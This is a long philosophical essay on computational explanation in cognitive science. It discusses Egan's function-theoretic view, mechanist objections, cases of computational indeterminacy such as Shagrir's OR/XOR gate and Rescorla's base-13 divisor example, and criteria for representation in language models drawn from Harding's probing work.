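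We can check this with numbers. Suppose that each unit of e represents a velocity of 2° per second to the right, that every 4 units of s represent 1° to the right, and that g is 8. A burst of 150 units that lasts 0.04 seconds raises s by 8 × 150 × 0.04 = 48 units, which represents 12°. The burst represents a velocity of 300° per second, and an eye that turns at that speed for 0.04 seconds does move 12°. The circuit mirrors the eye because both calculations give the same answer. (Zednik required a similar match, between f and f′, for the loan assessor.)

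If g were 6, s would rise by only 36 units, which represents 9°. The circuit would still be adding up its input, but mirroring would fail. The eye would jump 12° and then slide back to 9°. But if the muscles needed only 3 units for each degree, 36 units would represent 12° and mirroring would hold. So nobody can tell whether mirroring has failed without knowing what the circuit's states represent. The same is true of its input. If the burst represented acceleration, integrating it once would give a velocity, and the same circuit would be useless for holding the eyes in position.

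A change in the world can also make mirroring fail. In *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, Shagrir and Bechtel discuss how the visual system matches points in the left eye's image with points in the right eye's. If each image contains four dots, there are sixteen possible pairs, only four of them correct. Marr and Poggio proposed that the system looks for a matching in which each dot has at most one partner and disparity (the difference between a dot's positions in the two images) varies smoothly almost everywhere. This gives correct matches because a point on a surface is in only one place at a time and most surfaces are smooth compared with their distance from the viewer. In a world of spiky objects, the brain could carry out the same computation and match the wrong dots.

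Nothing comparable could happen to the eye circuit, because position is the integral of velocity in any world. Whether the circuit's signals represent velocity and position, however, depends on the facts.

Shagrir and Bechtel accuse Egan of disregarding the environment. This seems unfair to her 2017 chapter, which treats facts like the rigidity of objects as essential to the explanation. The remaining disagreement is narrower. Egan accepts any facts about the environment that show how computing the function helps, whereas Shagrir wants the same mathematical relation to hold inside and outside the system.

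Rumana criticizes that stricter demand in *Explaining Mechanism-Task Fit in Neuroscience*. In Marr's theory of edge detection, the visual system marks an edge wherever brightness changes more steeply than on either side, which is where the second derivative of brightness changes sign. Rumana points out that this method misses rounded edges and responds to glare, and that engineers now tend to use other methods. She concludes that Shagrir and Bechtel have confused the task with one of its solutions. In her view, a mechanism suits a task if it satisfies the constraints on doing that task better than chance.

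Her distinction applies to the eyes too. A catch that locked each eye wherever it stopped would hold it still without integrating anything. So mirroring explains why integration works, but it can't by itself explain why our brains integrate when another method would also have worked.

### The mechanists' objection

Kaplan and Craver think that function-theoretic models describe behaviour without explaining it. Their objection has roughly these steps:

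1. A mathematical function states which output goes with each input.
2. That pattern of inputs and outputs is what we wanted to explain, and describing a pattern doesn't explain it.
3. To explain how a system produces the pattern, we have to say what causes what inside the system.
4. The function alone doesn't mention any causes inside the system.
5. So the function explains nothing until someone maps its variables onto parts of the system and their causal relations.

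Egan mainly rejects the second step. She argues that the function doesn't describe the capacity we wanted to explain, such as holding the eyes still or grasping a cup. Given what we know about muscles, "it integrates velocity" explains how the eyes stay still, and someone could know that they stay still without knowing that the system integrates velocity. Her reply is less helpful for explaining the pattern of inputs and outputs itself. If someone asks why a calculator gives 12 for 5 and 7, "because it computes addition" nearly restates the question.

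Egan also denies that a function-theoretic model is just a summary of data. Kepler's laws describe how planets move, but the planets don't compute Kepler's laws, whereas according to the model, the brain produces a steady signal *by* computing an integral. This reply is less secure, because her condition for an adding machine doesn't obviously exclude planets. A planet's position and velocity now cause its position later, and someone could map both onto numbers. Egan adds that the solar system has no cognitive capacity that we need mathematics to explain. That may be true, but it makes the difference between computing a function and merely fitting it depend partly on what we want to explain.

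On the fourth step, Egan says the function does describe causal relations between a system's starting and ending states, though only very abstractly. She thinks an explanation can leave out most of the causal detail. For example, "Someone started it deliberately" can explain a forest fire without mentioning the wind or the chemistry of wood. She agrees that a complete explanation would include the algorithm and the nerve cells, but not that the function's explanatory force has to come from them. The fire example gives her only limited support, because arson is itself a cause. The example shows that an explanation can omit causal detail, which mechanists who distinguish sketches from schemas already accept.

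### Formal and causal dependence

In *On The Scope of Mechanistic Explanation in Cognitive Sciences*, Anna-Mari Rusanen and Lappi reject the third step. They argue that some explanations describe formal dependence rather than the causal dependence that Woodward's interventions test for. One thing depends formally on another if the connection follows from mathematics or from the nature of the task. They adapt Woodward's account to cover both kinds of dependence. In their view, a description of formal dependence explains something if it shows what would have been different under various circumstances, and so what makes the difference.

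In the eye circuit, for example, the input is zero once a burst has ended, whether the eyes are at 5° or 17°. A device whose output depended only on its present input would therefore send the muscles the same signal in both cases. So any device that converts velocity signals into position signals needs some kind of memory, whether it is made of nerve cells or gears. If the input had represented position, the device wouldn't have needed memory. We can work this out without looking inside the brain, and no experiment on the brainstem could change it.

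Mechanists might call this a contextual explanation, meaning one that describes a mechanism's surroundings. Povich counts such explanations as mechanistic. Rusanen and Lappi answer that mechanists mean surroundings located in space and time, such as a larger mechanism, whereas the requirements of a task aren't located anywhere. Kaplan and Piccinini have called positions like Rusanen and Lappi's "computational chauvinism", because such positions let researchers work out computational explanations without studying the brain. Rusanen and Lappi accept the label. They agree that the brain's details matter for explaining how a particular brain carries out a computation, but consider that a different question.

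In an earlier paper, *The Limits of Mechanistic Explanation in Neurocognitive Sciences*, Rusanen and Lappi make a further claim that is harder to defend. They say we can explain why a ganglion (a cluster of nerve cells) has the wiring it has by saying that the wiring computes a certain function. This reverses the usual direction of mechanistic explanation, since the computation explains the parts. But an animal could need a memory for eye position and not have one, and its eyes would then drift. To explain why the circuit exists, we also have to know that a causal process (evolution, development or learning) favoured brains that could do the task. The formal dependence specifies what that process had to achieve.

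### A lookup table and an adding circuit

Two simple devices with identical outputs help show what each side can explain. Both take two prices, each a whole number of pounds from 0 to 3, and display the total. One is a lookup table that stores an answer for each of the sixteen possible pairs. The other is a circuit that adds the numbers in binary, column by column, carrying when necessary.

| Question | Lookup table | Adding circuit |
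|---|---|---|
| Why is £5 the right total for items at £2 and £3? | The device adds, and so do prices | The same |
| Why does the output have three binary digits? | The largest total is 6, which is 110 in binary | The same |
| How does the device get from 2 and 3 to 5? | It reads the answer stored for that pair | It adds each column and carries |
| Why do all sixteen answers follow one rule? | Whoever filled in the table followed it | The columns and the carry guarantee it |

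Egan and Shagrir can answer the question about the right total without opening either device. The need for three digits is a good example of formal dependence, because it applies to any device that represents these totals in ordinary binary. Mechanists can explain how each device gets its answer, which the function alone doesn't show because both devices compute the same one.

Knowing the function also isn't enough to predict what will happen when something breaks. If someone changes the table's entry for 2 + 3 from 5 to 6, only that sum goes wrong. Cutting the wire that carries from the circuit's right-hand column makes the sum 2 too low whenever both numbers are odd, which is the case for four of the sixteen pairs. An engineer who knew only that the devices add could recognise these errors but couldn't predict their pattern.

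The question about the rule is awkward for both sides. A mechanist could describe all sixteen entries and how the table retrieves them without explaining why they are all sums. The explanation lies in how someone filled in the table, so it is causal but isn't about the table's present parts. Egan would say that the table produces correct totals by computing addition, which is true by her definition because the function is only a mapping. But this would be misleading if it suggested that the table does anything with the numbers. Her point about prediction is also weaker here. If twelve entries are correct, we can expect the other four to be correct only because we assume that one person filled in the whole table carefully.

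Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that devices which work in really different ways share only "numbingly dull" generalisations, such as that all mousetraps catch mice. Egan replies that if we know a device adds, we know what it will do with an enormous range of inputs. Our two devices take only sixteen pairs of inputs, but a device that added numbers from 0 to 255 would take 65,536, and the word "adds" would replace a very long list.

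### Three senses of "function"

Some of this dispute comes from the word "function", which has at least three meanings. It can mean a mathematical mapping, which is the sense Egan uses. It can also mean a causal role, i.e. what a part contributes to some ability of a larger system. Cummins's functional analysis uses this sense, and Egan warns readers not to confuse it with hers, although a functional analysis may include a mathematical function. Finally, it can mean a purpose, i.e. what something is for. The three come apart when the eye circuit leaks:

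| Sense | Healthy circuit | Leaky circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical mapping | A running total of velocity | A running total that fades |
| Causal role | Keeps the muscles at the right tension | Lets the eyes drift back to the centre |
| Purpose | To hold the eyes still | To hold the eyes still |

Someone who says that a ganglion has its wiring "because of its function" may mean the purpose it evolved to serve or the mapping it computes. The first is a claim about the ganglion's history, but the second does not explain how the wiring came to exist. Rusanen and Lappi's claim about ganglia sounds more convincing than it should if we don't distinguish these meanings.

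The distinction also affects one of Egan's main arguments, that function-theoretic descriptions let us call some outputs mistakes and purely physical descriptions don't. For example, we can say that a drunk person's hand missed the cup because the brain miscalculated the distance. But a mapping alone doesn't make any output a mistake. A calculator that gives 11 for 5 and 7 computes some mathematical function perfectly, though not addition. To call the 11 a mistake, we need a reason to think the calculator should be adding. Egan finds one in how the system works under normal conditions, such as when the person is sober or the calculator is dry. However, a badly designed calculator could give 11 under normal conditions, and we would still call it a mistake because people built the calculator to add.

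## Whether one physical system can compute two different things

Egan explains a system by naming the mathematical function it computes, which assumes that there is a particular function to name. Some very simple circuits make this doubtful, because two people can agree about every voltage in the circuit and still disagree about which function it computes, apparently without either being wrong. Philosophers call this a problem of individuation, i.e. of what makes something the particular computation it is. On the semantic view, this depends partly on the content of the system's states, while on the mechanistic account the system's parts and their functions are enough.

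### Relabelling a gate

A logic gate takes two binary digits and produces one. An AND-gate gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR-gate gives 1 if at least one of them is. In *The Role of the Environment in Computational Explanations*, Jens Harbecke and Oron Shagrir discuss a device that Mark Sprevak described in 2010. Its output is at 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and at 0 volts otherwise.

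| Input A | Input B | Output | If 5 V is 1 | If 0 V is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The fourth column is the table for AND and the fifth is the table for OR. Engineers could have reasons to prefer either. Suppose each input is at 5 volts while a worker holds down its button, and a factory press runs only when the output is at 5 volts. The press runs if the worker is holding the left button *and* the right one. Now suppose each input comes from a smoke detector that keeps its wire at 5 volts in clear air and at 0 in smoke, and an alarm rings when the output is at 0 volts. The alarm rings if there is smoke in the kitchen *or* in the hall.

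### Regrouping three ranges

Shagrir's own example, from 2001, is harder to explain away. His gate responds differently to low (0 to 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (5 to 10) voltages. To describe it with binary digits, we have to group the middle range with the low or the high one.

| Inputs | Output | Middle counts as 1, like high | Middle counts as 0, like low |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
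| low, middle | middle | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, high | high | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, low | middle | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| middle, middle | middle | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| middle, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | high | 1, 0 → 1 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, middle | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, high | middle | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 0 |

The gate computes OR with the first grouping and XOR ("exclusive or") with the second. XOR gives 1 when exactly one input is 1.

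Swapping labels can't turn OR into XOR. OR gives the same output for three of the four possible pairs of digits, while XOR gives each output for two pairs. Swapping 0 and 1 everywhere turns OR into AND, which also divides the pairs three to one, and turns XOR into its opposite, which also divides them evenly. So someone who says that AND and OR are the same computation under different labels can't say this about OR and XOR.

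### Changing what the states are about

In other cases, the labels and the grouping both stay the same and only the subject changes. *On the Relation of Computing to the World* (Rapaport, 2015) recounts an example from Jerry Fodor's "Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother" (1978), in which one computer simulates the Six Day War, another simulates a game of chess, and both go through exactly the same internal steps. That coincidence would be extraordinary, but Rapaport also mentions a less extreme case, a method for analysing X-ray diffraction data that can solve Sudoku puzzles after a few modifications. The shop's program and the age program are a smaller example, if each consists only of y = x + 5.

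*Computational Implementation* (2016), by Michael Rescorla, describes two machines that run the same code for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both exactly. The code uses Donald Knuth's version of Euclid's method, which starts by dividing the larger number by the smaller. If there is no remainder, the smaller number is the answer. Otherwise, the method repeats the division with the smaller number and the remainder. Given the numerals 115 and 20, the first machine finds a remainder of 15. Dividing 20 by 15 leaves 5, and dividing 15 by 5 leaves nothing, so the machine displays 5.

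The second machine does the same things with the same numerals and also displays 5. But it belongs to people who write numbers in base 13, where 115 means 187 (169 + 13 + 5) and 20 means 26. The greatest common divisor of 187 and 26 is 1. Rescorla argues in *Against Structuralist Theories of Computational Implementation* (2013) that running a program sometimes requires the right semantic properties as well as the right causal organisation. On his view, only the first machine runs the program for greatest common divisors.

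Rapaport, crediting Stuart Shapiro, objects that a machine built for base 13 would differ physically from one built for base 10. Common Lisp, for instance, has settings for the base in which it reads and prints numbers. With these set to 13, a machine would convert 115 to 187 internally, and the same code would then correctly give 1. This is true, but Rescorla's second machine is different, because it still calculates in base 10 while its owners read base 13. The objection does suggest a simpler description of the case, in which the owners have a decimal machine and are misreading it.

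In another of Rescorla's examples, a machine doubles the number of strokes on a tape, and there are several correct ways to read the strokes as numbers. Some textbooks write the number *n* as *n* strokes, some write it as *n* + 1 strokes (so that zero has a stroke too), and some use *n* + 1 strokes for inputs and *n* for outputs. Under these three conventions, the machine computes 2*n*, 2*n* + 1 and 2*n* + 2 respectively, so given the number 3 it produces 6, 7 or 8.

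| Case | What stays the same | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Sprevak's gate | The voltages and how we group them | Which group has the label 1 |
| Shagrir's gate | The voltages | Which ranges we group together |
| Stroke doubling and common divisors | The marks and the steps | Which numbers the marks stand for |
| War and chess | The whole series of internal states | What the states are about |

In Egan's terms, the number cases vary mathematical content, while the war and chess programs differ in cognitive content.

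### The argument for the semantic view

Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, bases his case for the semantic view on examples in which one system implements several computations at once. He calls it the master argument, and we can set out its steps like this:

1. A system's wiring often leaves open which of several computations it performs.
2. When we explain the system as a computer, we pick one of these computations and treat it as the one the system performs.
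3. Since the wiring fits all of them equally well, something else must make our choice correct.
4. Only the content of the system's states could do this.
5. So content is part of what makes the system's computation the one it is.

The first step requires only that one system implement a few rival computations. This is much weaker than Putnam's and Searle's claim that any system implements any program, so someone can accept it and reject theirs. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf argue in *The indeterminacy of computation* that a system's physical behaviour determines which function it computes only in special cases.

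In support of the second step, Harbecke and Shagrir point out that we take a cashier to be adding, and not also subtracting. They also cite Marr's work on how the visual system finds edges. Several mathematical operations would have found them, and Marr chose the second derivative because it took less computation. This example is awkward for the fourth step, because Marr's reason for choosing between the computations had nothing to do with what the states represent.

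*The semantic view of computation and the argument from the cognitive science practice* (2022) examines a separate argument for the semantic view, which is that cognitive scientists describe computations in semantic terms. This is weak evidence by itself, because a description can mention things that aren't essential to what it describes, as when people describe a road by the town it leads to.

### Picking a computation without content

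The best-known mechanistic account is Gualtiero Piccinini's. In *Computing Mechanisms* (Piccinini, 2007), he defines a computing mechanism as one whose function is to produce output strings from input strings, and possibly internal states, by a general rule. "Function" here means purpose, which lets him say that a machine has made a mistake without saying that its states represent anything. For example, a machine for sorting strings can put them in the wrong order even if the strings are meaningless. This definition also lets him deny that planets and digestive systems compute, since computing isn't their purpose.

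The rule must also be independent of the physical medium. Fuentes, in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*, explains this with Piccinini's comparison of a mousetrap and a machine that raises one number to the power of another. A mousetrap can be built from springs or from a laser and a cage, but it always has to act on a mouse. The other machine can work on anything with enough distinguishable states, such as voltages or water levels. Fuentes adds that semanticists and mechanists agree that brains process information and that processing information requires computing. Semanticists also hold that anything that computes processes information, whereas mechanists allow computation with states that carry no information.

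To find out which computation a mechanism performs, Piccinini looks at its normal interactions with the parts next to it. In an ordinary computer, these include what the keyboard sends to the processor and what the processor sends to the screen. He compares this with studying a plant, which absorbs many kinds of radiation, only some of which drive photosynthesis. A biologist who ignored where the radiation came from and what it did might be unable to tell which kinds mattered.

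This works well for Shagrir's gate. Suppose each input comes from a button that sends a high voltage when it is down and a low voltage otherwise. The gate's output is low with no buttons down, high with one down, and in the middle range with both down. If the output goes to a lamp that lights above 2.5 volts, the lamp lights when one or both buttons are down, which is OR. If the lamp needs more than 5 volts, it lights only when exactly one button is down, which is XOR. The lamp's threshold determines whether the middle range counts as high or low, and we can measure the threshold without deciding what anything represents.

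In *Individuation Without Representation*, Joe Dewhurst replies to Sprevak and Shagrir that we can individuate digits without mentioning representation. On his view, a mechanism's physical structure determines what it computes. Sprevak's device therefore performs one computation, the one in the first three columns of its table, and "AND" and "OR" are two names for it.

"The alarm rings if there is smoke in either room" and "the alarm stays silent only if the air is clear in both rooms" state the same fact, one with *or* and the other with *and*. Content doesn't help us choose between them either, because someone who knows that 0 volts stands for smoke still has to decide whether smoke or clear air should count as 1. So Sprevak's gate gives the semantic view little support.

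On the natural extension of this view, Shagrir's gate has three digits and computes a function with nine rows, which is neither OR nor XOR. Harbecke and Shagrir think such views make it too hard for two systems to compute the same thing. They imagine a replica of a person that is perfect except that one neuron has three stable states instead of two. If all the physically available computations count, the two brains have different computational structures, however alike they are in everything they do. The same would presumably be true of two laptops whose chips differed slightly.

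Dimitri Coelho Mollo's account is less strict about physical detail. According to Harbecke and Shagrir, he individuates a computation by its functional profile, the mapping from classes of input states to classes of output states. The profile leaves out what the states are made of, so a gate that uses 0 and 5 volts can perform the same computation as one that uses 0 and 10, or one that uses water pressure. On this account, Sprevak's device also has a single profile, whichever class we call 1.

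But a profile needs classes, and we can sort the states of Shagrir's gate into classes in more than one way. Coelho Mollo could use the finest classes to which the gate responds, but that brings back the nine-row function and the trouble with replicas. He could instead choose the classes the gate needs to distinguish to serve its purpose, and Harbecke and Shagrir note that he has considered appealing to purposes. That probably gives the right results for the lamps, but a gate's purpose usually depends on what surrounds it, so the profile would no longer be a fact about the gate alone.

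### How far out to look

Harbecke and Shagrir argue that looking at a system's immediate neighbours isn't always enough. Their example is a simplified aircraft marshaller, who directs pilots on the ground with arm signals. He raises one arm when he hears a beep in one ear of his headphones, and both arms when he hears beeps in both. At an airport, pilots move their planes only when both arms are up. On an aircraft carrier, helicopter pilots take one raised arm to mean that a wheel isn't properly out, so they lift off again. They also lift off when both arms are up.

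| Beeps | Arms raised | Pilots at the airport | Pilots on the carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Stay | Stay |
| One | One | Stay | Lift off |
| Two | Two | Move | Lift off |

Harbecke and Shagrir conclude that the marshaller computes AND at the airport and OR on the carrier, although the beeps and the arm movements are the same in both places. Their conclusion is a problem for Piccinini, who thinks we never have to look beyond an organism's sense organs and muscles to determine what its nervous system computes.

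It is less of a problem for mechanists in general. The pilots do the same job as the lamps, because their reactions determine whether one raised arm is treated like two or like none. These reactions are causes and effects, so a mechanist willing to include the pilots in the wider system can choose between AND and OR without asking what the signals mean. Someone could also defend Piccinini by saying that the marshaller does the same thing in both places, raising as many arms as he hears beeps, and that the difference lies in how the pilots react.

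So the example supports the third step of the semantic argument but not the fourth. Something external has to determine which computation the system performs, but it needn't be content. Shagrir's book discusses this "externalism without content" as an objection to the argument.

Harbecke and Shagrir also claim that a computational explanation needn't describe the causal chain between the system and its surroundings. Suppose the marshaller sits in the control tower, his colleagues whisper "beep" into his ears, and he presses buttons that make a robot on the runway raise its arms. He plausibly performs the same computation as before, though he now affects the pilots through a very different mechanism. Similarly, Marr and Hildreth's theory of edge detection relies on the fact that sudden changes in brightness often occur at the boundaries of objects, but doesn't describe how light from the objects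 reaches the eye.

This is a good point against the view that every link in the chain belongs in the explanation, but it doesn't show that causal connections are irrelevant. If the robot's arms jammed, the pilots would stop responding, and we would no longer have much reason to say that the marshaller was computing AND for them.

### Two kinds of indeterminacy

Philosophers speak of computational indeterminacy when a system's physical behaviour doesn't settle what it computes. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* that the term covers two phenomena. The first concerns how we group physical states into abstract states, as with Shagrir's gate. The second concerns how we interpret those abstract states, as when we decide whether four strokes mean 4 or 3. By this division, Sprevak's gate is an example of the second kind, since its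 two voltages stay in separate groups and only the labels change.

The replies to the semantic view don't work equally well for both kinds. Neighbouring components can determine how to group states, as the lamps do. It is harder to see how they could determine whether a row of strokes stands for 3 or 4 if nothing outside the machine depends on the answer. But a mechanist can deny that this second kind is about which computation the machine performs. On this view, the machine doubles rows of strokes whatever the strokes stand for, and the war and chess programs are one program with two uses. Rapaport reports that Piccinini holds a similar view, on which what matters is how symbols differ in shape, not what they mean.

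Grouping also casts doubt on the second step of the semantic argument, that we pick one computation. If both lamps are connected to Shagrir's gate, one lights when someone presses at least one button, and the other lights when someone presses exactly one. An engineer explaining the whole circuit would say that the gate serves simultaneously as an OR-gate for the first lamp and as an XOR-gate for the second. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf suggest that a single neuronal structure in the brain might similarly perform several cognitive functions. If they are right, it would be a mistake to insist on a single computation for each structure, although we would still need to say which computation the gate performs for each lamp.

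### Why this doesn't settle what explains behaviour

The examples show that a description of a device alone does not always determine which familiar function it computes. This is clearest for Shagrir's gate, because OR and XOR aren't just different names for one pattern. None of the examples shows that only content could settle which function is computed. Mechanists have a reasonable answer in each case, though some of their answers rely on facts well outside the device.

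Knowing what makes something a particular computation isn't enough to know what explains its behaviour. Harbecke and Shagrir take the first issue, individuation, to be about what computations are, and explanation to be about the models and descriptions scientists use to understand and predict things. They think it reasonable to expect a connection between the two, but don't argue that there is one.

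Even if the semantic view is right, and the gate in the fire alarm computes OR because 0 volts stands for smoke, that content could help make the gate an OR-gate without helping to cause the alarm to ring. The explanation of why the alarm rang last night could still be that smoke reached the kitchen detector, the voltage on its wire fell, and the gate's output fell with it.

Suppose the mechanists are right that Fodor's war and chess programs are one computation. A historian who asks why the simulated war ended differently from the real one will still want to know which numbers stood for tanks and whether the programmer got the tanks' range wrong. Content would be part of that explanation even if it didn't help determine which computation the program performs. Rapaport makes a similar distinction for Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on a tape. He says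 "Which Turing machine is this?" has one answer, given by its instructions, but "What does this Turing machine do?" has an additional answer for each way of interpreting the symbols.

The two issues are harder to separate in Egan's account, because her explanations depend on which function a system computes. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir agrees with her that computational theories mention only vehicles and mathematical content, but argues that a more specific kind of content determines which mathematical function the system computes. Egan responds in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that if such content is only a gloss, as she believes, and it helps determine the function, then describing the system as computing that function is partly a gloss too.

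When a lamp's threshold or a pilot's reaction determines which function the system computes, she could avoid this conclusion, since those are causal facts about the system's surroundings. In *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir also argue that scientists can choose rationally between accounts of what a system computes despite the indeterminacy. Physical evidence often fits several hypotheses too, and they think the considerations scientists use to choose among those can also single out one computational account. Marr's preference for the more economical operation is perhaps an example. But a good reason for choosing a description isn't necessarily what makes it true, and Egan and Shagrir disagree about what makes it true.

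## What gives an internal variable its content, and what the content explains

In the fire alarm, 0 volts stands for smoke because an engineer connected the wire to a smoke detector and intended that meaning. Nobody did this for the states of a brain, or for the mediating state $s_3$ in the loan assessor. If these states stand for anything, something else must make it so. Egan (2014) notes in *How to think about mental content* that most philosophers expect an account of content to give each state a definite content and to allow for the state being wrong. Many add that the account shouldn't use notions like meaning or reference, because that would presuppose what it should explain. This last demand is part of what Egan calls the received view.

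### Correlation and role

The simplest answer is that a variable gets its content from what it reliably correlates with. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the usual examples, such as smoke carrying information about fire and thermometers carrying information about temperature. These correlations exist whether or not anyone interprets them, and researchers can measure them.

But explaining content by information or correlation leaves little room for error. In Fred Dretske's sense, a state carries the information that there is a fire only if there really is one, so information can't be false. A looser notion of correlation doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a state in an image classifier becomes active for dogs and also for foxes in dim light. We would like to say that it represents dogs, and that its response to the foxes is an error. But it correlates even better with "dog, or fox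 in dim light", and if that is its content, its response to the foxes is correct.

Another answer is that a state's content depends on its role in the system, meaning what leads to it and what it leads to. This account suits logical words well. For example, a state that arises when a system accepts both P and Q, and that leads it to accept each separately, plausibly means "P and Q". Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, reports that some researchers favour this kind of account for language models.

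The problem with role theories is that a variable's internal role doesn't determine what it refers to in the world. For example, x has the same role in y = x + 5 whether it stands for a fee or an age. Harding describes two repairs. One adds a separate theory of what states refer to, and the other counts connections outside the system as part of a state's role. Role theories also make content fragile, because learning one new inference changes the roles of many states at once, and perhaps all their contents.

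Williams and colleagues mention another family of theories, based on structural correspondence, in which internal states represent things by mirroring the relations among those things, as a map does. Such correspondences are easy to find, so these theories need a criterion for which ones matter.

### What a state is for

In Dretske's later work and Karen Neander's theory, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it gets this function from natural selection or learning. This allows for error, because a state can fail to perform its function. The standard example is a frog that snaps at passing flies. If a state in its brain has the function of indicating flies, the state is wrong when a pellet thrown past the frog triggers it.

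However, evolution may not have settled whether the state's function is to detect flies. In the frog's habitat, flies, frog food and small dark moving things nearly always go together, so selection that favored detecting one also favored detecting the others. Neander thinks the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving, in which case the frog is right about the pellet. Ruth Millikan, who looks at how the rest of the animal uses the state, thinks it represents food. Egan thinks the choice depends on what a scientist wants to explain. "Fly" suits an account of the frog's place in its environment, "food" one of its survival, and "small dark moving thing" one of how the mechanism works.

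Appealing to history also has the odd consequence that an exact copy of the frog, assembled by chance this morning, would have no states that represent anything, even though it would catch flies just as well.

Nicholas Shea combines several of these ideas. On his account, internal states have content when they have a relation to the world that the system can exploit, such as correlation or correspondence, and internal processes use them to perform a task. Harding explains that the task has to be a fairly robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised, and that the correlation has to help explain how the system performs it. This narrows down what the frog's internal state could represent. Snapping at small dark things persisted because it fed frogs, so the correlation with food seems to explain more than the correlation with darkness. But the result depends on how we describe the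 task, and "catching food" and "catching flies" are equally good descriptions of what the frog's ancestors did.

### Programs that people write and programs that learn

Ordinary software seems easier, because programmers have intentions and often a specification, a written description of what the program should do. The specification provides a standard for error. If the specified delivery charge is five pounds, a program that adds six is wrong, however smoothly it runs. But intentions aren't enough to give a variable its content. If a programmer names a variable "price" but connects it by mistake to customers' ages, the name doesn't make those values prices.

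When a program learns, something other than a specification has to give its variables their content. Intentions still help with inputs and outputs, since the loan assessor's developers decided that RISK would stand for the risk of default. For $s_3$, the obvious replacement is training. Training kept $s_3$ because it helped predict who had defaulted in the bank's records, much as evolution kept the frog's detector. But the frog's problem arises here too, because if foolhardiness and past poverty went together in the records, training would have kept $s_3$ whichever of them it tracked.

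Harding points out that the task is in one way easier to identify for trained networks than for animals, because developers write down the quantity that training optimises. But language models are trained in several stages with different objectives, and people then use them for tasks that no stage optimised directly. She avoids the problem by stipulating the task, so a state represents something only relative to that task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts stipulating the task for particular applications but argues that a general account of representation should avoid it. That seems right for the question of what a state means, though it matters less to an engineer who already knows which task she cares about.

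### Harding's three criteria

Harding doesn't defend any one of these theories. She takes three conditions that philosophers with different theories widely accept, and turns them into tests. A pattern of activations represents a property of the inputs if:

1. it bears information about the property (information);
2. the system uses that information to perform its task (use);
3. it could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property (misrepresentation).

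She calls these building blocks for a theory and doesn't claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

To test for information, researchers train a probe for the property, which is a diagnostic classifier like those that Hupkes and colleagues used on nested sums, and check it on inputs it hasn't seen. Harding measures information by how much the activations h reduce uncertainty about the property Z:

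$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

H(Z) is our uncertainty about the property before we know the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If half of all inputs have the property, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe that is always 90% confident in its answer and is right 90% of the time has an average loss of about 0.47 bits. The remaining uncertainty can't be larger than this loss, so the activations carry at least 0.53 bits of information about the property.

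A probe can accurately decode information that the network doesn't use. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this with throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent it.

To test whether a network uses information in its activations, Harding proposes removing that information, leaving everything else unchanged, and seeing whether the network does worse. Her example is BERT, a language model that can fill gaps in sentences. Suppose it correctly prefers "waves" to "wave" in "The man with the children … at us". If it relies on information about which nouns are singular, removing that information should make the two verbs about equally likely. But the same activations may also carry information about the structure of the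 sentence, and damaging this second kind of information could produce the same result. Nobody knows exactly how the rest of the network uses the activations. Harding therefore asks for an intervention that reduces the information available to every plausible probe, and she treats which probes are plausible as an open problem.

Misrepresentation matters to her because people usually want to explain a network's failures. She imagines a case in which BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. Researchers could alter the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains that if such a correction improves performance, that is evidence of misrepresentation.

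*Representation in large language models* rejects the third criterion on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats the criterion as redundant given the paper's own standards of accuracy and use.

### Comparing two faces

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) applies the criteria to a single variable. In its example task, someone sees two shapes and two faces. The right answer is "yes" if the shapes match and the facial expressions match, or if neither pair matches. A simple program for the task has inputs $A_1$ and $A_2$ for the shapes and $A_3$ and $A_4$ for the faces, with 1 for a smile and 0 for a frown. $B_1$ is 1 if the shapes match, $B_2$ is 1 if $A_3 = A_4$, and the output $C$ is 1 if $B_1 = B_2$.

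Geiger and colleagues argue that $B_2$ represents whether the faces have the same expression. Its value correlates perfectly with that property, and C depends on it. If both faces are smiling and someone sets $B_2$ to 0, it has the wrong value, and C will be wrong too as long as $B_1$ is right. They assume from the start that the inputs and the output already have content. Without that assumption, the wiring inside the program supports only part of each claim:

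| Criterion | What the wiring shows | What else one needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Information | $B_2$ is 1 exactly when $A_3 = A_4$ | $A_3$ and $A_4$ vary with the expressions on two faces |
| Use | Changing $B_2$ changes C | The task is to give the right value of C |
| Misrepresentation | Someone can set $B_2$ to 0 when $A_3 = A_4$ | 0 is then the wrong value |

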